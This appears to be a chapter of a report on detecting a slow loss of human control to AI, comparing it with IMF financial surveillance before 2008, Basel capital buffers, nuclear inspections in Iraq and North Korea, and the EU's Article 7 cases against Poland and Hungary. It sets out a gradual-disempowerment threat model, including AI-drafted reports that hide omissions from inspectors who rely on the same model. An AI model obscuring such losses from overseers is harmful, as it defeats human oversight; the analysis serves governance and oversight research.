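AI governance may be where ozone governance was in March 1985, when the Vienna Convention set up a framework for research and discussion but no controls. The Montreal Protocol added controls within two and a half years. The "common understandings" on AI might also grow into commitments, although the United States, which pushed for the ozone limits, voted against appointing the AI panel. The understandings will go to a UN review during the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027, when the Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue should continue.

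## Financial surveillance before and after 2008

Regular monitoring can also fail, as it did in finance before 2008. Economists call it surveillance when officials watch countries or markets for accumulating risks, either continuously or at regular intervals. The danger grew slowly as households borrowed against houses whose prices kept rising and banks resold the loans in forms that few buyers understood. Finance is an easier case than the imaginary ministry, because the build-up ended in a crash that nobody could overlook. Yet most of the officials monitoring for trouble saw little until 2007.

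### Who was watching

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that run short of foreign currency, did much of the monitoring. Its economists visit each member country, usually once a year, question officials and write a report for the IMF's Executive Board, which represents member governments. The IMF calls these visits Article IV consultations, after a clause in its founding treaty. It also publishes two regular global reports, the *World Economic Outlook* and the *Global Financial Stability Report*.

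In 1999, after a series of financial crises in emerging economies, the IMF and the World Bank launched the Financial Sector Assessment Program, a voluntary program in which specialists examine a country's banks and supervisors in depth. The same year, the Group of Seven rich countries set up the Financial Stability Forum so that finance ministries, central banks and supervisors could compare their observations. The Forum had no power to compel its members to act. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, which serves central banks, hosted the Forum's small staff and employed economists who studied how financial crises begin.

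### A warning sign published in 2002

Borio and Lowe (2002), in *Asset prices, financial and monetary stability*, looked for signs that preceded past crises in 34 industrial and emerging economies. For each country and year, they calculated the credit-to-GDP gap, which is the ratio of private credit to GDP minus that ratio's long-run trend. The gap can widen after one year of very fast lending or several years of slightly fast lending, so it captures gradual changes that a yearly growth rate misses. They calculated each year's trend only from data up to that year, because a policymaker at the time would have had no later data.

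An alarm triggered by a gap of 4 percentage points caught 79% of the 38 crises in the data, counting only alarms in the year of the crisis or the year before. It went off falsely in about 18% of the other years. An alarm triggered by yearly credit growth of 8% caught 74% of the crises but went off falsely in roughly 35% of the other years.

Even the better alarm gave many false alarms. Thirty-four countries over 30 years give at most 1,020 yearly observations, so an 18% false alarm rate means up to about 175 years of false alarms for the 30 crises it caught. Some of these alarms were only early. When Borio and Lowe counted an alarm as correct if a crisis followed within three years, false alarms fell by about a fifth. When they also required share prices to be 40% above trend, false alarms fell below 5% of years, but the alarm caught only 42% of crises. It missed several in South East Asia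 and Latin America, where property prices seem to have mattered more than share prices. Borio and Lowe could not test this because few countries had comparable property price records.

*Whither monetary and financial stability* (Borio and White 2004), presented to central bankers in August 2003, explained why such a build-up might go unnoticed. A central bank that responds only to inflation has no reason to raise interest rates while inflation stays low, even if credit and asset prices are climbing together. The banking crises in Japan, the Nordic countries and East Asia had all followed long periods of rapid and fairly steady growth. Borio and White offered this as a reasonable interpretation that deserved further study, and did not claim to have tested it fully. An economy heading for a crisis could have excellent headline statistics, as could the prosperous country whose citizens have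 lost their say.

Both papers carried a notice that the views were the authors' own and not necessarily those of the BIS. Central bankers heard the warning, but it came from a few economists, and no government had to respond to it.

### What the IMF told its members

The fullest account of the IMF's own part is *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which works independently of IMF management. The office found that between 2004 and mid-2007 the IMF gave few clear warnings of the dangers that led to the crisis, and that its main message was still optimistic as late as April 2007.

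The *Global Financial Stability Report* mentioned many of the relevant risks, including complacent investors and the spread of complex financial products, but only in general terms. It did not estimate how large the losses might be, and its headlines were reassuring. In April 2006, shortly before American house prices peaked, the IMF noted the rise of unconventional mortgages but concluded that a weaker housing market would probably do little damage to the financial sector.

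The IMF did warn for years before the crisis that large trade imbalances might cause a sudden fall in the dollar. During the crisis, investors bought dollars for safety instead. A monitoring body can therefore warn persistently and still miss the danger, because its staff already have a particular disaster in mind.

The IMF's chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, came much closer. At a conference in August 2005 he warned that new financial products and badly designed incentives were making markets riskier, and that a loss of confidence could stop banks from lending to one another. The IMF put his speech on its website, but his concerns did not influence its work programme or its main reports. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office heard several explanations for this, including rivalry between departments, and concluded that it had been unclear who should follow up.

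The largest gap in the monitoring was the United States, which declined repeated IMF requests between 2004 and 2007 to assess its financial sector. The evaluators regretted this but doubted that an assessment would have found the problem. Britain accepted a follow-up assessment in February 2006. The assessors noted the growth of risky mortgages but still described the British banking system as "one of the strongest among advanced economies". Two years later the British government nationalised the mortgage lender Northern Rock.

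The IMF did better where it expected trouble. Since 2001 it had run a Vulnerability Exercise, which screened emerging economies internally for signs of crisis. Using data from September 2007, the exercise gave a medium or high vulnerability rating to every country it covered that later requested an IMF-supported programme. The IMF left out advanced economies, although some senior staff and board members had suggested including them as early as 2003–04. Some senior staff said it would have been uncomfortable to tell those governments they were included. In 2009 IMF staff applied a new version to figures available in 2006, and it rated the United States, Britain and Iceland as having a high risk of crisis. Staff had designed the new version after the crash, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems, but it suggests that part of the failure lay in the choice of countries to examine.

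### Iceland, August 2008

Iceland's banking sector grew from about the size of the country's yearly output in 2003 to almost ten times that size. In June 2007, *Iceland-2007 Article IV Consultation* (2007), the concluding statement of an IMF mission, described the country's medium-term prospects as "enviable". An IMF public notice that year cited stress tests, which simulate heavy losses, as a sign that the banks could survive extreme shocks. One member of the IMF's board, however, remarked that Iceland was essentially functioning like a hedge fund, borrowing abroad to buy foreign assets. After the 2007 consultation, the IMF went about six months without a mission chief for Iceland.

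In August 2008 an updated IMF assessment of Iceland's banks concluded that "stress tests suggest that the system is resilient". It listed many weaknesses but counted the banks' growing deposits, including those from savers abroad, as a step towards safety, mentioning only in passing that such savers might withdraw their money. The IMF's yearly report on Iceland's economy, issued the same month, gave a much stronger warning of severe financial strain if foreign funding stayed scarce. Iceland's three largest banks collapsed in October, and on 24 October the IMF announced an outline agreement to lend the country $2.1 billion.

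Stress tests of that period typically left out cash shortages, which brought down the Icelandic banks. The reassurance was also specific, recent and backed by a detailed inspection. A minister who wanted to wait could have quoted it, even though the inspectors' colleagues had reached a gloomier view in the same month.

### Why the warnings got no further

The evaluators put much of the blame on how IMF staff thought and worked together. They found groupthink, a close-knit group's habit of discussing problems without questioning its shared assumptions. Most staff were macroeconomists who believed that market discipline would keep large banks out of serious trouble. Staff also deferred to the authorities in the largest economies, who had better access to banking data and employed many highly qualified economists. Departments worked separately, and in one survey almost half of the respondents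 who worked on particular countries seldom or never used the *Global Financial Stability Report*.

Some staff who had doubts kept them quiet. Several senior staff felt that expressing strong contrary views could "ruin one's career", and many staff thought there were limits to how far they could criticise the governments with the largest shares in the IMF. Direct pressure was less important, according to the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office. Staff reported no pressure from the United States over the messages in their reports, although some other large countries pushed them to soften criticism.

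Figures on credit growth and bank borrowing were available, but IMF staff ignored or misread them, so a shortage of data was not a core cause either. In 2004 the US Federal Bureau of Investigation publicly warned of an "epidemic" of mortgage fraud. In April 2008 the IMF estimated, without any additional access to data, that financial losses might reach $1 trillion. Senior officials in some advanced economies called the estimate alarmist.

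The evaluators acknowledge that they worked with hindsight, and they relied partly on interviews. People interviewed after a crash have good reason to remember their earlier doubts better than their confidence. The finding about data is more reliable because anyone can check what was public in 2006. It suggests that better measurements of human influence would not be enough on their own, since analysts can have the right figures and still explain them away.

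### Giving warnings a recipient

The Financial Stability Board, which succeeded the Forum in 2009, has more members, including large emerging economies, and a stronger mandate to monitor weaknesses in the financial system. Its decisions are still not legally binding on members. The IMF added advanced economies to its Vulnerability Exercise and made financial stability assessments compulsory every five years for the 25 most important financial centres, so the United States can no longer decline them. The evaluators welcomed these steps but noted that the IMF had recognised the need for similar ones after earlier crises and had not carried all of them out.

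The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) created the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) to monitor risk across the EU's whole financial system. The ESRB can issue a warning when it identifies a significant risk and a recommendation when it thinks somebody should act. A recommendation may go to the EU as a whole, a member state, the European Commission, or a European or national supervisor, and the ESRB decides case by case whether to publish it. According to its *Recommendations* page, the ESRB then checks compliance through an "act or explain" mechanism, which requires recipients to do what it recommends or justify not doing so.

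The ESRB has no binding powers over its member institutions, according to the Banco de España's page *European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB)*, and the ESRB's *Building on a decade of success* (2024) describes its tools as soft law. A government can therefore keep explaining why it has not acted. But the procedure does establish who has to respond, which nobody at the IMF had settled after Rajan's speech. It also requires more of governments than the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance does.

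### From a number to an action

The Basel III banking rules go further by linking an indicator to a specific measure, the countercyclical capital buffer. Capital is money a bank has raised from shareholders or kept from its profits, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Regulators require banks to hold capital in proportion to their risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. The buffer is extra capital that national authorities can require during a credit boom and release when conditions worsen, so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending.

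The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) sets out the calculation in three steps. First, the authority divides all credit to households and non-financial firms, including borrowing from abroad and from lenders other than banks, by GDP. It then subtracts the ratio's long-run trend to get the gap that Borio and Lowe had studied. Finally, it converts the gap into a buffer. If the gap is below 2 percentage points, the buffer is zero. Above that it rises in a straight line, reaching 2.5% of risk-weighted assets at a gap of 10 points, and it stays at 2.5% for any larger gap. Between the two limits:

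buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

A gap of 6 points is halfway between the limits, so it gives a buffer of 1.25%. The last column below shows what the rule would mean for a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets.

| Credit-to-GDP gap | Buffer | Extra capital for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0% | None |
| 4 points | 0.625% | €625 million |
| 6 points | 1.25% | €1.25 billion |
| 8 points | 1.875% | €1.875 billion |
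| 12 points | 2.5% | €2.5 billion |

The result is a guide that authorities must calculate and disclose, but they can set a higher or lower buffer if they explain what other information they used. They should review the figures at least every quarter. They give banks up to 12 months' notice of an increase, while a cut takes effect immediately. Foreign banks that lend in the country must hold the buffer against those loans too, which keeps them from undercutting local banks.

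The committee chose the gap after comparing it with other indicators, including bank profits, loan losses, and share and property prices. Profits worked well for the United States and Britain before 2008 but poorly elsewhere. Loan losses were useless in good times because they were low in both ordinary and dangerous expansions. Any AI alarm that relied on complaints would have the same weakness.

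The committee intended the buffer mainly to help banks survive a bust, with any restraint on the boom as a side benefit.

### The trouble with trends

The gap depends heavily on the trend, which nobody can observe directly. The Basel Committee estimates it with the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard statistical tool that fits a smooth line to the data. A number called lambda sets how smooth the line is. Economists usually choose 1,600 for business cycles in quarterly data. The committee chose 400,000, which produces a much smoother trend, because credit cycles last much longer. It uses a "one-sided" version of the filter, so the trend at each date depends only on data available by then.

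In *The Unreliability of Credit-to-GDP Ratio Gaps in Real Time*, US Federal Reserve economists Edge and Meisenzahl (2011) studied the credit-to-GDP gap, the difference between the ratio and its trend. Using American data, they compared the gap as policymakers would have seen it at the time with the gap calculated later, when more years of data existed. The revisions were as large as the gap itself. They came mainly from the filter, which estimates the trend poorly at the end of a series because it has no later data to use, and less from corrections to the credit and GDP statistics.

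Suppose a country's credit is 150% of GDP and the estimated trend is 144%. The gap is 6 points, so the guide calls for a buffer of 1.25%. Credit then keeps growing for a decade without a crisis. When economists re-estimate the trend with the new data, they find that it was 150% in the original year, so the gap had been zero and the banks had not needed the extra capital. The error could equally run the other way, and authorities might then learn too late that they should have required more.

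*The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* accepts that many criticisms of the gap have merit but maintains that, across many countries and crises, it is a robust single indicator of growing financial weakness. Giese found in British data that the gap had signalled past crises in advance and that Edge and Meisenzahl's objection did not appear important there. Quast still considers the gaps unreliable and adds that a regulator whose indicator keeps changing may lose credibility.

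The two sides are partly answering different questions. The gap can be useful as a warning even if later data revise it, provided it gives that warning more often before crises than at other times. Borio and Lowe's test, which used only past data for each trend, suggests that it did. But the criticism does undermine the precision of the rule. If later data can move the gap by 6 points, an authority can defend raising the buffer as a sensible precaution but cannot be confident that 1.25% is right and 0.5% is wrong.

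### What carries over to a slow loss of control

Surveillance of a slow loss of control would need a named recipient for each warning, and that part of the redesign is easy to copy. If a body found that the imaginary ministry's officials could no longer draft regulations, it could address a recommendation to the government, which would have to act or explain publicly why it had not. An explanation such as "the software is cheaper" would at least give the member of parliament from the ministry's fourth year a specific claim to dispute.

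Officials also need to decide in advance what action a warning will trigger, because otherwise they have to debate the remedy while the problem grows. Milder actions can rest on weaker evidence. A false alarm makes banks hold some extra capital, which the authority can release at once, so regulators can tolerate a noisy indicator. A rule requiring a ministry to keep some staff in practice at drafting would be a similarly modest precaution, but a rule making it abandon its software would need much stronger evidence.

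Financial thresholds rest on evidence that has no equivalent for loss of control to AI. Borio and Lowe could choose a threshold of 4 points because they had decades of comparable credit data and 38 crises against which to test it. There is no record of a society losing its influence to AI, so nobody can test how many such losses an indicator would have caught or how often it would have raised a false alarm. Some countries have long records of labour's share of income, but these cannot show at what level people lose their say. Other aspects, such as how often officials overrule software, have no comparable records. Finance had a similar gap in its property price data, and filling it took years even though people buy and sell houses everywhere.

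A moving trend would also be a poor baseline for a steady decline. The Hodrick-Prescott filter penalises changes in the trend's slope, so it doesn't penalise a straight line. If the share of decisions that officials made without AI fell by the same number of points every year from the start of the records, the trend would match the decline exactly and the gap would always be zero. A fixed baseline, like the ozone treaties' 1986 level, avoids this problem.

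Finance also had the advantage that the crash exposed the mistakes of the people who had been reassuring everyone. Within four years, the IMF had published a detailed account of its own failure. If people lost control of the economy or the state without a crash, officials could keep giving the same reassurance for decades, and nobody would have an obvious reason to check whether it was true.

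## Whether an international body can see its own members losing control

An international body could check a government's assurances that it remains in control, but it would have to start by asking that same government. A government that is slowly handing its decisions to AI may not know that it has lost anything, and its neighbours have no instrument to detect the loss. After a reactor accident, by contrast, the government responsible at least knows that its reactor has failed, and its neighbours can measure the fallout.

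Suppose the body sends the imaginary ministry a yearly questionnaire asking whether officials remain in control. In the fifth year, an official passes the form to the drafting system, which searches the files, finds that a named person approved each regulation and each batch of benefit claims, and writes that officials remain in full control. The official signs the reply, which matches the records, and nobody has lied. If the ministry's software had also absorbed the year's errors, as Niu fears administrative AI will, the files would hold little to contradict the reply.

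Kulveit and colleagues expect a state in this position to keep its democratic forms, including oversight boards, but the boards would struggle to control the interconnected AI systems that carried out policy. People might find those systems' decisions too complex to review, and any review might itself depend on more AI. Such a state would still answer yes to every item on a questionnaire about forms, such as whether parliament votes on laws and whether a person signs each decision.

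If governments had to approve the report, as they approve the IPCC's summaries, delegations could agree to let each other delete awkward sentences.

Comparing members with one another may not help either. Suppose officials in 30 countries draft 90% of regulations without AI in one year and 40% five years later, with the share falling at about the same speed in every country. A body that compared each country with the average would find no outliers. Such a shared decline is quite likely, because competition pushes all states to adopt AI. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many social systems have no outside reference point for measuring how well they serve people.

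The body's own staff may also depend on AI. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the ministry's system leaves something important out of one report in ten, and that a reviewer misses one such omission in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one report in a hundred has an omission that nobody notices. If the reviewer relies on the same model as the ministry, the model will probably rate the missing fact as unimportant again, and close to one report in ten has an unnoticed omission. Only a few companies make advanced models, so the ministry and its inspectors could easily share one.

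### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Nuclear inspectors also depended on the government they were inspecting. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and its inspectors check the declaration. Iraq joined the treaty in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They found the declared material in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council discovered a large secret Iraqi programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the earlier inspectors had not entered.

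The earlier inspectors had done what governments expected of them. Iraq's agreement with the agency covered all its nuclear material, but in practice inspectors checked only the sites the government had listed. They could ask for a special inspection elsewhere if they had grounds for suspicion, but an accurate list of declared material was unlikely to give them any. Like Iraq's declaration, the ministry's questionnaire can be correct in every entry and still leave out the important information.

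The agency did better in North Korea soon afterwards because it tested physical traces. North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium once. When the agency analysed samples from the plant in 1992, the results suggested that it had done so several times. The agency asked to inspect two more sites, North Korea refused, and the matter went to the Security Council.

In May 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that countries can add to their existing ones. A country that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, research on nuclear fuel that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit places beyond the declared facilities, usually with 24 hours' notice, and can ask on as little as two hours' notice to see any building on a site they are already visiting. They can also take environmental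 samples, for example by wiping surfaces with a cloth. Enrichment leaves uranium particles that are very hard to clean away.

The protocol also lets the agency draw a broader conclusion. Once inspectors have finished a full evaluation of a country that has accepted the protocol, the agency can report that all nuclear material there remained in peaceful use. If a country has just the older agreement, the agency reports this only for declared material. Readers can therefore tell from the wording how much the inspectors could check.

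Accepting the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA's nuclear inspectors wider access, is voluntary. It is in force in more than 140 countries. Iran, which has worried inspectors for over 20 years, followed it for some years without ratifying it and stopped in 2021. Governments agreed to the protocol only after the 1991 Gulf War had exposed a secret nuclear program in Iraq that inspectors had missed.

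The AI case differs from Iraq's because Iraqi officials knew what they were hiding, and defectors helped inspectors find it. The ministry is hiding nothing, so it might well let inspectors in, but it has no secret for a defector to reveal.

### Poland, Hungary and Article 7

The European Union has tried to judge a slow institutional decline that happened mostly in public. Article 7 of its founding treaty lets member states act against another member over breaches of shared values such as democracy and the rule of law. The Council of the EU's *Article 7 procedures* describes the article as a last resort.

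The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* sets out the steps. First, ministers in the Council can find a clear risk of a serious breach, after hearing the country concerned. A third of the member states, the European Commission or the European Parliament can propose this. Next, the heads of government in the European Council can find a serious and persistent breach. Only a third of the member states or the Commission can propose that, so the Parliament cannot start this step however much evidence it has. Both findings need the Parliament's consent. After a finding of persistent breach, the Council can suspend some of the country's rights, including its vote.

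Under Article 354 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020), the accused country does not vote and does not count towards the total. The rules apply to the other 26 members as follows.

| Step | Votes needed | Opponents who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a clear risk of a serious breach | 21 (four-fifths) | 6 |
| Finding a serious and persistent breach | No votes against, though members may abstain | 1 |
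| Suspending rights | 19, representing 65% of the population | 8, or fewer if they include large countries |

The Commission began the procedure against Poland on 20 December 2017, over laws that let the government interfere with the courts. Two days later Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, promised that Hungary would be an "insurmountable roadblock" to any punishment, according to DW's *Hungary will block punitive action on Poland* (2017). In September 2018 the Parliament began the same procedure against Hungary. Since the treaty excludes only the accused country from the vote, Poland and Hungary could protect each other.

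*The EU vs Hungary* (Pőcze, 2026) reports that Poland and later Slovakia made unanimity impossible, and that the Council could not even find the four-fifths of its members needed to send Hungary recommendations. The Council held hearings instead. After the ninth, in October 2025, the Danish minister Marie Bjerre said that Hungary "continues to reject the concerns" (Agence Europe, *"Hungary continues to reject concerns", laments Marie Bjerre*).

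The European Parliament had enough information to act sooner. It had expressed serious concern about Hungary in 2012, and a 2013 report by one of its members, Rui Tavares, had raised the possibility of using Article 7. Pőcze attributes much of the delay to party politics, since the Parliament's largest group protected Orbán's party, whose seats helped the group stay the largest. In *Existence of a clear risk of a serious breach by Hungary* (2025), a resolution passed by 415 votes to 193, the Parliament blamed the Commission and the Council for contributing to the erosion of Hungarian democracy by failing to act decisively.

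Elections changed the situation in both countries. After a coalition led by Donald Tusk took over in Poland, the Commission concluded that the clear risk had gone and decided to end the case on 29 May 2024, according to its *Withdrawal of the reasoned proposal under Article 7(1) TEU procedure concerning Poland* (2024). The human rights federation FIDH called this premature in *Rule of law in Poland*, partly because its members had documented violations that the original case did not cover. In Hungary, Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of 199 seats on 12 April 2026, on a record turnout of 79% (eucrim, *Hungary*, 2026).

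The Hungarian case is still open. Genovese (2026), in *MEPs on track to end article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary*, reported in September that a decision was likely in early 2027. Closing the case requires two-thirds of the votes cast in the Parliament, or 480 if all 719 members vote. Members of the Parliament visited in late October and saw many positive changes but still had some concerns, according to Karóczkai (2026), in *Az EP-delegáció szerint sok pozitív változás történt Magyarországon, de maradtak még aggályaik*. One unresolved issue is a law restricting children's access to books and films about homosexuality, which the new government had not repealed by September. In December the Socialist group was asking for further reforms, and closing the case had become linked to bargaining over the Parliament's mid-term reshuffle, according to Euronews' *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's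 bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny* (2026).

So in nine years the member states have never formally found even a risk in either country. Freezing funds had somewhat more effect. From 2022 the EU suspended some of Hungary's funds under separate rules, which a qualified majority can apply. Pőcze argues that this never changed Orbán's mind and mainly hurt students, researchers and towns run by the opposition. But the European Commission (2026) links several of the new government's reforms to talks about those funds. The freeze seems to have influenced a government that already wanted to change.

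Article 7 would probably work even less well against a slow loss of control to AI. Judges, broadcasters and campaigners in Hungary could say what they had lost, but the ministry's claimants get their money sooner than before and may not notice a loss. Six governments are enough to block a finding of risk, and far more than six might rely on AI as much as the accused government and expect to be accused next. Voters ended the stalemate in both countries, but they might not be able to do so again, because a new government would inherit the ministry's software and officials who could no longer work without it.

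### The dispute over democratic decline

Members of the European Parliament could at least agree on what to look for in Hungary. Political scientists disagree about whether democracy has been declining worldwide at all, and their dispute is the best available guide to how a less visible loss of control would look in the data.

The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) research project asks several experts to rate each country on detailed scales, then uses a statistical model to combine their ratings and adjust for how strict each expert is. Science News' *Is U.S. democracy in decline?* reports that V-Dem counted 11 countries becoming more autocratic in 2003 and 42 in 2023.

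Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked instead at indicators that need little judgement, such as how incumbents fare in elections, what limits leaders face, and how free the media are. They found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. They suggest the discrepancy may have arisen because experts became biased towards harsher ratings, or because leaders switched to subtler methods that the indicators miss. They cannot rule out that the world is becoming less democratic only in ways that take judgement to detect, but they say the existing evidence does not justify that claim.

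Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024) replied for the V-Dem side in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They put "objective" in quotation marks and argue that measuring democracy requires balancing how much of it a measure covers against the risk of bias. An election result is easy to record, but it does not show whether a judge feels free to rule against the government or whether an editor has dropped a story out of fear. Somebody also has to decide which easily observed facts count as democracy.

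V-Dem's figures give its side some support. If experts had simply become more pessimistic, scores should have fallen nearly everywhere, but the 42 countries are fewer than a quarter of those the project covers. The objection still has some force, because news coverage concentrates on particular countries and could make experts more pessimistic about those.

*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024), by another team, tries to combine the two kinds of evidence by using observable facts alone to predict the scores of three well-known democracy indices. The predicted scores show backsliding, but it begins later and is milder than some of the original indices suggest, with at most a modest decline in the average. The two camps also disagree less than the headlines implied. Little and Meng write in their rejoinder, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), that everyone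 in the debate agrees that democracy is eroding in at least some countries.

Hungary shows what each method can miss. Counting incumbents' defeats would have revealed nothing unusual about Orbán's repeated re-elections, since popular leaders also win. The expert view, which the Parliament adopted when it called Hungary an electoral autocracy in 2022, might have suggested that voters could not remove him. Voters did remove him, although a government can tilt an election heavily in its own favour and still lose.

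A gradual loss of control to AI would be harder to detect with either method. The indicators that Little and Meng prefer would still look normal, because elections would still take place, incumbents would still lose some of them and nobody would need to jail a journalist. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2024) recommends event data for following erosion, but a tally of events would also have little to record. That leaves expert judgement, but a body whose experts reported a loss that no count could confirm would meet the same objection as V-Dem. The objection would be fair, because experts who had spent years reading about AI taking over might well see it happening in the ministries they were rating.

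### Evidence that does not come from the government

Air samples exposed CFC-11 production that no government had reported, and cloth wipes can expose undeclared uranium. A body watching for a loss of control would want evidence that, like these samples, does not depend on the government concerned. Purchasing records show which AI systems a ministry buys. Suppliers could report how many drafts the ministry requests from those systems and how often officials send one back with changes. But contracts are often confidential, and a supplier that reported on its customers might lose them. If the supplier were American and the ministry European, the reporting would also look a lot like espionage.

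Outside groups can fill some of the gap. Before the Council's hearing on Hungary in June 2026, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026), a human rights organisation, published its own review of the areas covered by the Article 7 case and recommended changes. Such groups learn a great deal from people's complaints, but the ministry produces few complaints. They are also easy to weaken. Orbán's government did so by depriving advocacy groups of money.

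A surprise exercise would be the closest equivalent to the wipe samples that nuclear inspectors take. Inspectors would arrive with a day's notice, choose ten officials at random, and ask them to draft a short regulation and decide twenty benefit claims with the AI system switched off. The result would not depend on the ministry's records or self-assessment. However, it would show only whether officials could do the work, and those who passed might still never overrule the system in their daily work. Governments would also have to consent, and some would refuse.

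The same exercise would make comparisons between countries more useful, but only while some of them still draft without AI. The body would therefore need to test officials early and keep the results to detect a decline shared by every member. It could also ask a few members to keep some offices free of AI as a reference group, but those members would bear the burden for everyone else's benefit.

Independent experts could judge what the exercises miss, such as whether a minister ever seriously considers an option that the software did not suggest. V-Dem asks several experts the same question and adjusts for how strict each one is. Doing the same here would reduce the effect of any one expert's mood, but not of a mood they all shared. Suitable experts would be hard to find, because people who know a ministry well enough to judge it have often worked for it or its suppliers.

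The body's employees would also need protection, because IMF staff were reluctant to criticise the largest members. Long, non-renewable appointments and a rule against governments asking for an inspector's removal would each remove one reason for caution. Neither would protect the budget, which the members would still pay. To guard against its own dependence on AI, the body could have people write one inspection report in ten from the original notes, without AI, and compare it with the version staff prepared in the usual way. If the AI-assisted versions regularly left out things that the people had noticed, the body would have evidence that its own use of AI was weakening its reports. This check would take time and money, and a member looking for savings would probably cut it first.

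Publishing reports without the members' approval would stop governments from deleting sentences about themselves, but a government that dislikes a report might refuse the next visit. The Council of Europe's committee against torture, which inspects prisons and police stations, compromises by keeping its reports confidential until the government concerned agrees to publish them. If a government refuses to cooperate or to improve conditions, the committee can vote by a two-thirds majority to make a public statement. A body for AI could go further and publish every report after a fixed period, with the government's reply attached. If a government let nobody in, the body could follow the nuclear agency's practice and report only that the systems the government had declared appeared to be under human control.

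## Indicators and criteria for declaring a slow loss of control

Inspectors with access to a ministry still need to know what to measure and how much change should require action. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measurable indicators that could provide evidence of how much influence people still have over the economy, culture and the state. Most of their suggestions are a line long. Using any of them to trigger a warning requires decisions about definitions, data and starting points, and those decisions can matter more than the trend itself.

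### What workers earn

Labour's share of income is the part that goes to people as pay and benefits rather than to the owners of companies, land and machines. It tracks dependence on human work, which is central to the gradual disempowerment argument. Statistical offices calculate it from business, tax and survey records, and the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, compares it across countries. According to UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers' share of wealth* (2024), output per hour grew by 58% between 2004 and 2024 while labour income grew by 53%. Labour's share therefore fell by about 3% of its starting level in twenty years, too slowly for any single year to stand out.

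The American decline has been steeper. The Bureau of Labor Statistics measures what businesses outside farming pay for labour as a percentage of the value they add (Nordqvist, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*, 2026). This share was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). The Commerce Department instead divides pay and benefits by the income of the whole economy, and got 49.6% for the third quarter. That puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026). Kulveit and colleagues used a third dataset, which gave about 60%. An alarm set at 50% would have gone off only on the Commerce Department's measure.

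Part of the difference comes from how self-employed people's income is counted. Jared Bernstein asks in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* whether a business owner's income is wages or profit. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates how much of it is pay for work, whereas the Commerce Department's measure of pay and benefits covers only employees.

The fall in the US labor share of national income is also weak evidence about AI. In a November speech, the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr said that the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). That was two decades before chatbots became popular. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York compared the decline since the pandemic with earlier business cycles and found a similar pattern (Liberty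 Street Economics, 2026). AI may still be adding to the fall. Fortune (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh expect an AI productivity boom to make America richer, and that analysts have started asking who will get the money, since profit margins keep breaking records.

How alarming the 2026 figure looks depends on the comparison period. S&P Global (2026) gives averages for the 1980s, the 1990s and the years since 2020. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* gives the figure for early 2000.

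| Baseline | Labour's share | Fall to 52.8% |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2000 | 63.9% | 11.1 points |
| Average of the 1980s | 62.4% | 9.6 points |
| Average of the 1990s | 61.7% | 8.9 points |
| Average since the start of 2020 | 55.5% | 2.7 points |

Revisions can also change whether an alarm goes off. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported the first estimate for the first quarter of 2026 as 54.1%, but the bureau later revised it to 53.7%. An alarm set for anything below 54% would have gone off only after the revision. Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity* reports that the bureau said it had also revised an earlier record low, so a higher figure became the new record low.

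Even a perfectly measured labour share would show what people earn, which is only loosely related to their influence. A country could keep a high labour share while a few thousand executives and engineers took much of the pay. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares governments that tax AI instead of workers to oil states. This suggests a second useful indicator, the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on work, which finance ministries already know. This indicator would be misleading whenever a government cut income tax for ordinary political reasons.

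### AI's output, spending and decisions

Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to measure AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. National accounts have traditionally grouped firms' payments for AI with their other purchases of software and services, so measuring AI's share would require sales records from AI companies and accounts from their customers. Falling prices could also hide growth in the work AI does. Suppose AI does a tenth of an economy's work and earns 2% of GDP. If it does a fifth of the work the next year at half the price per task, it still earns 2%.

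Two other indicators come closer to measuring control: how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and what fraction of major corporate decisions they mostly make themselves. Companies have this data in their payment systems and software logs. Banks could also supply some of it if AI agents had to identify themselves when making payments.

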